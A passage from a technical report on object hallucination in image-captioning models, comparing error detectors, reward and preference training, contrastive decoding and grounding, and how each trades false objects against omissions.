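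Fieback and colleagues did not compare MetaToken with a position baseline, but they ranked its inputs by how early a selection procedure picked them, and position came last. Position may still have been important, because the procedure tends to pass over an input when those already picked carry the same information. Attention, which ranked second, changes with position. The third-ranked input, the sum of the log probabilities of every token up to the object, grows in magnitude with each token, so it roughly tracks position.

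### Predicting an error before the first word

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, tried to predict errors before a model writes anything. They gave each of eight models an image and a question, saved the internal vectors just before the first word of the answer, and trained a small network to predict from these vectors whether the answer would contain a hallucination. GPT-4 labelled the answers by comparing them with the correct ones, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200.

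The best vectors came from the last token of the question, which can combine information from the image and the text. In the final layer, they gave an average AUROC of 87%, compared with 69% for vectors from the image encoder alone.

HALP is the only one of these four studies that includes a model with fewer than 4 billion parameters. For SmolVLM2, which has 2.2 billion, AUROC was 90% with vectors from the final layer and 93% with vectors from three-quarters of the way through the decoder. A small model's vectors can therefore be useful for detecting errors.

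But the test used 10,000 questions, two-thirds of them yes-or-no, and no captions, so the relevant baseline is question type rather than word position. SmolVLM2 hallucinated on 20.5% of questions about attributes and 2.6% of those about relations, so a detector could do fairly well just by recognising the type of question. Kogilathota and colleagues don't report how well question type alone predicts hallucination. Within single types, the average AUROC across models was 88% for objects, 80% for attributes, 71% for relations, and 46% for questions about time and video, which is slightly worse than guessing.

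A single warning before the first word would also be less useful for captions. A program might use it to decide whether to send the image to a larger model, but the warning would not show which of ten objects named in the caption was not in the image.

None of the four studies tested a dedicated captioner such as ViT-GPT2. Its captions are one short sentence, so position within the caption can't vary much, and detectors that depend on position would probably lose most of their advantage.

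### How many warnings are right

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because real objects usually far outnumber false ones. Let *b* be the share of mentions that are false, *s* the detector's sensitivity (the share of false objects it flags) and *c* its specificity (the share of real objects it leaves alone). The share of warnings that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

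If 20% of 1,000 mentions are false, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 160 of the 200 false objects but also 160 of the 800 real ones, so half of its 320 warnings are wrong. If the scores for real and false objects follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUROC of about 88%, higher than the average of any single method in the Princeton study.

A larger share of the warnings are wrong when the captioner is more accurate. If only 5% of mentions are false, about the rate for BLIP-Large on COCO, the same detector flags 40 false objects and 190 real ones, so about five in six warnings are wrong.

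At settings that caught 80% of the false objects, MetaToken wrongly flagged 15.9% of the real objects in InstructBLIP's captions and 18.8% of those in mPLUG-Owl's. Of all the objects it flagged, 37% were false for InstructBLIP and 65% for mPLUG-Owl. The share was higher for mPLUG-Owl mainly because 30.2% of its object mentions were false, compared with 10.4% of InstructBLIP's.

HaloProbe's published precision (92.5%) and recall (95.8%) measure how well it recognises real objects. Together with its accuracy of 90.0%, they imply that it caught only about 60% of the false objects and that a little over 70% of the objects it flagged were false.

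False alarms can make a caption worse if a program acts on them automatically. LURE, an earlier correction method, flags doubtful objects and has a version of MiniGPT-4 rewrite the caption. When Fieback and colleagues applied it to InstructBLIP's captions, it flagged 42% of the real objects, and the share of false mentions rose slightly, from 10.4% to 10.9%. They suggest that the rewriting model replaced real objects with false ones. When they used MetaToken to flag objects instead, at a setting that flagged only 9.4% of the real ones, the share fell to 9.8%.

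Deleting flagged objects avoids new errors but creates omissions. In the example with 1,000 mentions, it would lower the share of false mentions from 20% to 6% but also remove 160 real ones. Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged in LLaVA-1.5's captions. CHAIR_i fell from 15.2% to 5.2% and CHAIR_s from 51.6% to 17.6%. F1, which combines precision and coverage, stayed at about 75%. Since precision rose, coverage must have fallen, by roughly five percentage points. Checking flagged objects with a separate detector, instead of deleting them all, would keep more of the real ones.

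## How training against hallucination affects what captions leave out

Deleting doubtful objects from a finished caption makes it more accurate but less complete. Training can have the same effect, because a model can lower its hallucination score by naming fewer objects. Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a version of InstructBLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they rewarded only a low CHAIR_i, the captions' coverage of the objects in COCO images fell from 71.3% to 20.6%.

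### Rewarding precision alone, or precision and coverage

The reward behind that collapse was 1 − CHAIR_i. This is the caption's precision, the share of the objects it mentions that are in the image. Nguyen and colleagues also tried an F1 score, which combines precision with coverage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

Here are both rewards for three captions of the invented kitchen photograph, which contains objects from eleven COCO categories. Each object counts once, even if a caption mentions it several times.

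| Caption | Real objects | False objects | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman." | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| "A woman sitting at a table with a laptop." | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| A long caption that includes a phone and a spoon | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

With precision as the reward, "A woman." is a perfect caption. Suppose a caption names *M* objects, *T* of them real, and the image contains *P*. The model could add one more object, which has a probability *p* of being real. On average, this raises precision only if *p* is above *T*/*M*, so a caption with no errors can only lose by naming anything else. F1 equals 2*T*/(*M* + *P*), and adding the object raises it if

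$$p > \frac{T}{M+P} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

For the long caption, that threshold is 38%, so the F1 reward favors mentioning some objects that are probably not in the image. Training for CIDEr also encourages this kind of guessing.

A model could also get a high F1 score by writing a bare list of objects. To keep the captions readable, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty at every token for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. They trained only a sequence of 20 vectors placed before the request, leaving InstructBLIP's weights unchanged.

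| Training reward | Precision | Coverage | CHAIR_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.9% | 71.3% | 60.9% |
| Precision | 93.7% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| F1 | 93.2% | 70.2% | 17.8% |

The precision reward lowered CHAIR_s by 3.4 points more than the F1 reward did, but it also reduced coverage by 50 points. With the F1 reward, the model lost almost no coverage while naming far fewer false objects.

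The result comes from a single training run, and the rewards used the same COCO labels as the test. Captions also shrank from 110 tokens to 81 with the F1 reward, so they may have lost details that COCO doesn't label. But the method doesn't need human labels, and CHAIR_s was 22.3% when an object detector supplied the labels instead, still far below the original.

### Preference optimisation

A more common way to train against hallucination is preference optimisation. The training data consists of pairs of captions for the same image, one preferred and one rejected. People or other models can choose between them, or a program can make the rejected caption by inserting false objects. Most methods use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or something close to it. For a preferred caption *y*⁺ and a rejected caption *y*⁻, the DPO loss is

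$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+ \mid v)}{p_0(y^+ \mid v)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid v)}{p_0(y^- \mid v)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability given by the model being trained, and *p*₀ is the probability given by the original model. The function σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly each pair affects training. The loss falls as the preferred caption gains probability relative to the rejected one.

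Suppose the preferred caption of the kitchen mentions a laptop, and the rejected one mentions a laptop and a phone. Training could lower the loss either by making "phone" depend more on the image or by making the model name fewer things after the laptop, and nothing in the formula favours the first solution.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had trained with preference optimisation. RLAIF-V learned from other AI models' feedback, CHAIR-DPO from a reward based on CHAIR, and CSR from scores it gave its own responses, adjusted with CLIP. HA-DPO learned from pairs of captions in which the rejected one contained inserted hallucinations. Each model was asked to describe the same 500 COCO images in detail.

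| Version | CHAIR_i | Coverage | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

All four versions hallucinated less but mentioned fewer of the objects in the image. Lee also calculated F1 from precision and coverage, counting each kind of object once per caption, and found no significant improvement for any version.

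The same change shows up in answers to yes-or-no questions. RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original on POPE because it answered "yes" less often. When Lee shifted the original model's answers to match each trained version's rate of "yes" answers, the original's accuracy came within 0.8 points of that version's.

### Why caption length did not explain the lost objects

The trained models may hallucinate less simply because they stop sooner. To test this, Lee added a constant to the logit of the token that ends a caption. A positive constant makes the original model stop earlier, and with greedy decoding the text before that point stays the same. Lee could therefore shorten the original model's captions to match a trained model's average length or coverage, then compare the remaining errors. The CHAIR_i values below for the shortened captions are calculated from the gains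 Lee reports.

| Version | CHAIR_i | Original, cut to the same length | Original, cut to the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 14.4% (no cut needed) | 7.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 12.4% | 6.8% |

Cutting the untrained model's captions to match the trained versions' length reproduced at most 22% of the improvement in these three versions. Cutting them to match coverage reproduced 61% to 86% of it, and 58% to 74% on another 500 images. Much of the apparent gain in accuracy can therefore be achieved by cutting the untrained model's captions short. Cutting captions short can't explain the rest, which is about 4 points of CHAIR_i for RLAIF-V. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to separate from the effect of shorter captions.

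Controlling for caption length does not work because the trained models use the extra words for something other than new objects. At equal coverage, their captions were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's shortened captions. The trained models mainly dropped objects that the original model would have mentioned late. The three trained models left out 3–7% of the real objects in the first third of the original's list and 36–51% of those in the last third. The original model also makes most of its mistakes in these late mentions, so training seems to have removed real and false objects together.

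### Recovering the missing objects

When Lee made the trained models less likely to end their captions, they wrote more, but RLAIF-V recovered only 2% of its lost coverage, CSR 4% and CHAIR-DPO 9%. About 95% of the extra object mentions repeated something already in the caption. This suggests that these three models didn't leave objects out merely because they stopped too soon. HA-DPO, which had lost much less coverage, recovered 58%.

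The original model's caption of the same image named almost half of the real objects that these three versions had missed. Lee used the original captions to restore some of the missing objects without further training. Whenever the original caption named an object that the trained model's caption left out, a program checked the probability the original model had given the word. If that probability was high enough (above about 28% for RLAIF-V), the program added the sentence "There is also a … in the image."

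On a separate set of 500 images, this brought all three versions to within one point of the original model's coverage, but only 41–45% of the added objects were real. CHAIR-DPO's coverage rose from 64.6% to 79.5%, but the share of distinct objects that were false also rose, from 7.6% to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the original model. RLAIF-V kept more of its advantage, with 21.6% false. Recovering the objects this way undoes most of the training's reduction in false objects. Checking each candidate with a detector before adding it might preserve more of that reduction, but Lee didn't test that.

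### Counting false and missing facts separately

CHAIR and coverage measure only listed objects. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) extends the comparison to colours, counts, positions and text. Its experiments used Qwen3-VL-32B, which is much larger than the models covered in this report, so the pattern of results is more relevant here than the scores.

The researchers first tried a reward in which a commercial model, Gemini 3 Pro, gave each caption one overall score. Hallucinations fell quickly during training, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when Gemini had no reference caption to compare against. A single score doesn't show whether a caption improved by correcting a claim or by dropping it.

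In the alternative, Gemini lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image. Either caption can be wrong. Let *D* be the number of differences, *E* the model's errors weighted by severity, *E*_ref the reference's errors weighted in the same way, and *W* the largest weight. One version of the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E - E_{\text{ref}}}{2WD}$$

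Suppose Gemini finds five differences between the model's caption of the kitchen and the reference caption. The model's caption mentions a phone that isn't there, a severe error with a weight of 1.6, and leaves out the clock, a mild error with a weight of 1. The reference has one mild error. The reward is 0.5 − (2.6 − 1)/(2 × 1.6 × 5), or 0.40. A caption with fewer or milder errors than the reference would score above 0.5.

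Changing the weights changes which kind of error the model makes. The table gives averages per caption on 160 images with human-written reference captions.

| Weights (mild, moderate, severe) | False claims | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

For each additional fact the captions left out, they contained about two fewer false claims. This trade-off may suit someone who can't check the caption, but not someone searching a photo library.

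The count of missing facts is less certain than the count of false claims. Three experts checked about 300 of Gemini's labels and agreed with 87% of them. But when a second commercial model judged the same captions, its counts correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false claims and 0.33 for missing facts.

### Training for shorter captions

The preference-trained models wrote long captions with fewer objects. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* shows that training data can also produce the reverse. It compares two models of about 2 billion parameters with the same design and training procedure, one trained on a public dataset and the other on a more concise selection of it. DatologyAI, which ran the study, sells this kind of data selection.

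| | Ordinary data | Concise data |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length (characters) | 2,449 | 993 |
| False claims per caption | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Share of checkable claims that are supported | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Share of listed items mentioned | 62.4% | 63.0% |

The concise model's captions were 59% shorter and contained 19% fewer false claims, with no loss of coverage. The researchers attribute the improvement to the shorter captions. By their figures, the concise model made about twice as many false claims per character, although they describe its accuracy per character as similar.

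The ordinary model's captions contained roughly 13 checkable claims each and the concise model's roughly 12, estimated by dividing the number of false claims per caption by the share of claims that were unsupported. The shorter captions made nearly as many claims in less than half the space, so most of what they left out was padding. Each claim was about as reliable as before, or slightly more so.

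These results need some caution because errors and coverage were measured on separate sets of images, and the model that judged the claims used only reference captions. Still, the results show that a captioner can write much less without naming fewer things, so a developer who wants short alternative text from a small model may not have to accept more omissions.

### Contrastive decoding

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how it chooses words. The method that Ren and colleagues use to weaken the language prior, by comparing predictions with and without the image, is an example of contrastive decoding. VCD (Visual Contrastive Decoding) distorts the image instead of removing it. Ren and colleagues' adjustment to the logits amounts to this formula for the probability of a word *w*:

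$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto \frac{p(w \mid v, t)^{1+\alpha}}{p(w \mid t)^{\alpha}}$$

Here *v* is the image and *t* is the text so far, including the request. With α = 0, the probabilities don't change. With α = 1, the program squares the normal probability, divides it by the probability without the image, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the caption of the kitchen has reached "On the table there is also a", and only three words can come next. The probabilities in the first two columns are made up.

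| Word | With the image | Without the image | After adjustment (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| bowl | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| mug | 30% | 15% | 51% |

Contrastive decoding changes the greedy choice from "phone", which is not in the photograph, to "mug", which is. The bowl is also in the photograph, but it loses probability too because the words alone had already made it likely. A real object can therefore become less likely to be mentioned if it is what one would expect in the scene. This is one way contrastive decoding could reduce coverage, although the model may still name the bowl later.

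Ren and colleagues also made a version that sets α separately for each token. They had found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's predictions with and without the image were closer together when it hallucinated. If γ is the difference between the two sets of predictions, the formula is

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(1 + \tanh\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

This gives an α between 0.8 and 1.6, with higher values when the image changes the predictions less. At the average differences they measured, α would be about 1.59 for hallucinated answers and 1.45 for the others, so the correction is only slightly stronger for the answers that need it most.

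The adjustable version raised accuracy on POPE by up to 6.5 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.2 for Qwen-VL-7B. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't measure how much a caption covers. The gains may not carry over to captions, since VCD improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers without reducing the share of its captions that contained a false object. Contrastive decoding also needs a second run of the model for every token, which matters on a laptop or phone.

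Other methods that leave the weights unchanged edit the model's internal vectors. *From Suppression to Repair* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 pairs of true and hallucinated descriptions to learn how the vectors for the two differ. While the model writes, the method moves vectors that resemble those of hallucinated descriptions towards those of true ones. This cut CHAIR_s by between 13.9% and 46.8%, depending on the model, and LLaVA-1.5 ran at about 81% of its normal speed.

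Their main measure of caption quality was BLEU-1, which rose by an average of 28%. BLEU-1 depends on the share of a caption's words that also appear in the human captions. Removing extra detail from a long caption can raise the score, so the increase does not show that the captions still covered as much of each image.

The main tests in both studies used 2023 models whose language models had about 7 billion parameters, so the gains could be quite different on current small models. Results for another method suggest they would be smaller. When Xie and colleagues strengthened attention to the image, CHAIR_s fell much less for Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B than for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

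### Training on object locations

A model would plausibly invent fewer objects if it were trained to locate them, which is known as grounding. Developers often include this training in one of two forms. With referring expressions, the model receives a description such as "the cat under the table" and gives the coordinates of a box around the cat, or receives the box and writes the description. In grounded captioning, the model writes a caption and inserts a box's coordinates after each object it mentions.

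*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) tested both kinds of grounding data by training otherwise identical models with and without them. The table compares captions of about ten words from models trained with neither kind and models trained with both. The images are from Objects365, which has more categories than COCO and was not used in training.

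| Language model | CHAIR_i without | CHAIR_i with | Coverage without | Coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 13.0% | 12.3% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.4% | 12.6% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 12.5% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

Only Llama-3 improved by more than a point, and even its CHAIR_i barely changed on COCO. Adding grounded captioning to training on referring expressions made the models' bounding boxes clearly more accurate, but it did not reliably make their captions more truthful.

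The researchers then required the grounded models to include boxes in their test captions. On COCO, CHAIR_i rose or fell by about a point at most, while coverage fell by 5 to 8 points. On Objects365, CHAIR_i fell by up to 2.4 points and coverage by 2 to 4. Having to supply boxes evidently made the models name fewer objects, but it didn't stop them from inventing some. One model described a woman who wasn't in a painting and drew a box for her. Another put a box around a rhino and labelled it an elephant.

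The models in this study had less training than many released ones, and the researchers accept that grounding might help at a larger scale.

### Whether the trade-off is necessary

A single model can usually reduce false objects by naming only the objects it rates as most probable, but it then leaves out more. Naming less probable objects usually has the opposite effect. Across different models, however, fewer false objects don't necessarily mean more omissions. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* found no such pattern among six large video-captioning models. Annotators checked each model's captions for 196 clips, both as a whole and one time window at a time. The correlation between the models' rates of important omissions and factual errors was −0.02 in the window-by-window check and +0.71 in the whole-caption check, whereas a trade-off would have made it clearly negative.

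Of the Qwen3.8-27B captions that left out something important, 67.6% also contained a factual error, compared with 41.3% of the captions that did not. Difficult clips could cause both problems.

The same study explains how a trade-off between omissions and false claims can appear where there is none. If 20 of 100 captions have an omission, 20 have a false claim, and the two errors are unrelated, then on average four captions will have both, 16 only an omission, 16 only a false claim, and 64 neither. Among the 36 faulty captions, only four of the 20 with an omission also have a false claim, while all 16 without an omission have one. Omissions seem to protect against false claims, but only because this comparison excludes the 64 captions with neither error. In the video data, the correlation between the two errors was −0.52 among rejected windows and −0.01 among all 4,672.

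Six models are too few to rule out a moderate trade-off between hallucinations and omissions. The study also compared finished models, and a better model can make fewer errors of both kinds, so the comparison can't show what happens when a developer trains one model to hallucinate less.

The training experiments are more relevant to that question, and some of them greatly reduced hallucination with little loss of coverage. Nguyen and colleagues' F1 reward lowered CHAIR_s by 43 points and coverage by about one. RLAIF-V lost 12 points of coverage on COCO, but only 1.8 on AMBER, which has its own images and object lists. Its rate of false mentions on AMBER fell from 7.5% to 3.0%. Lee cut the original model's AMBER captions until their coverage matched RLAIF-V's, and this reproduced only 20% of the drop in false mentions.
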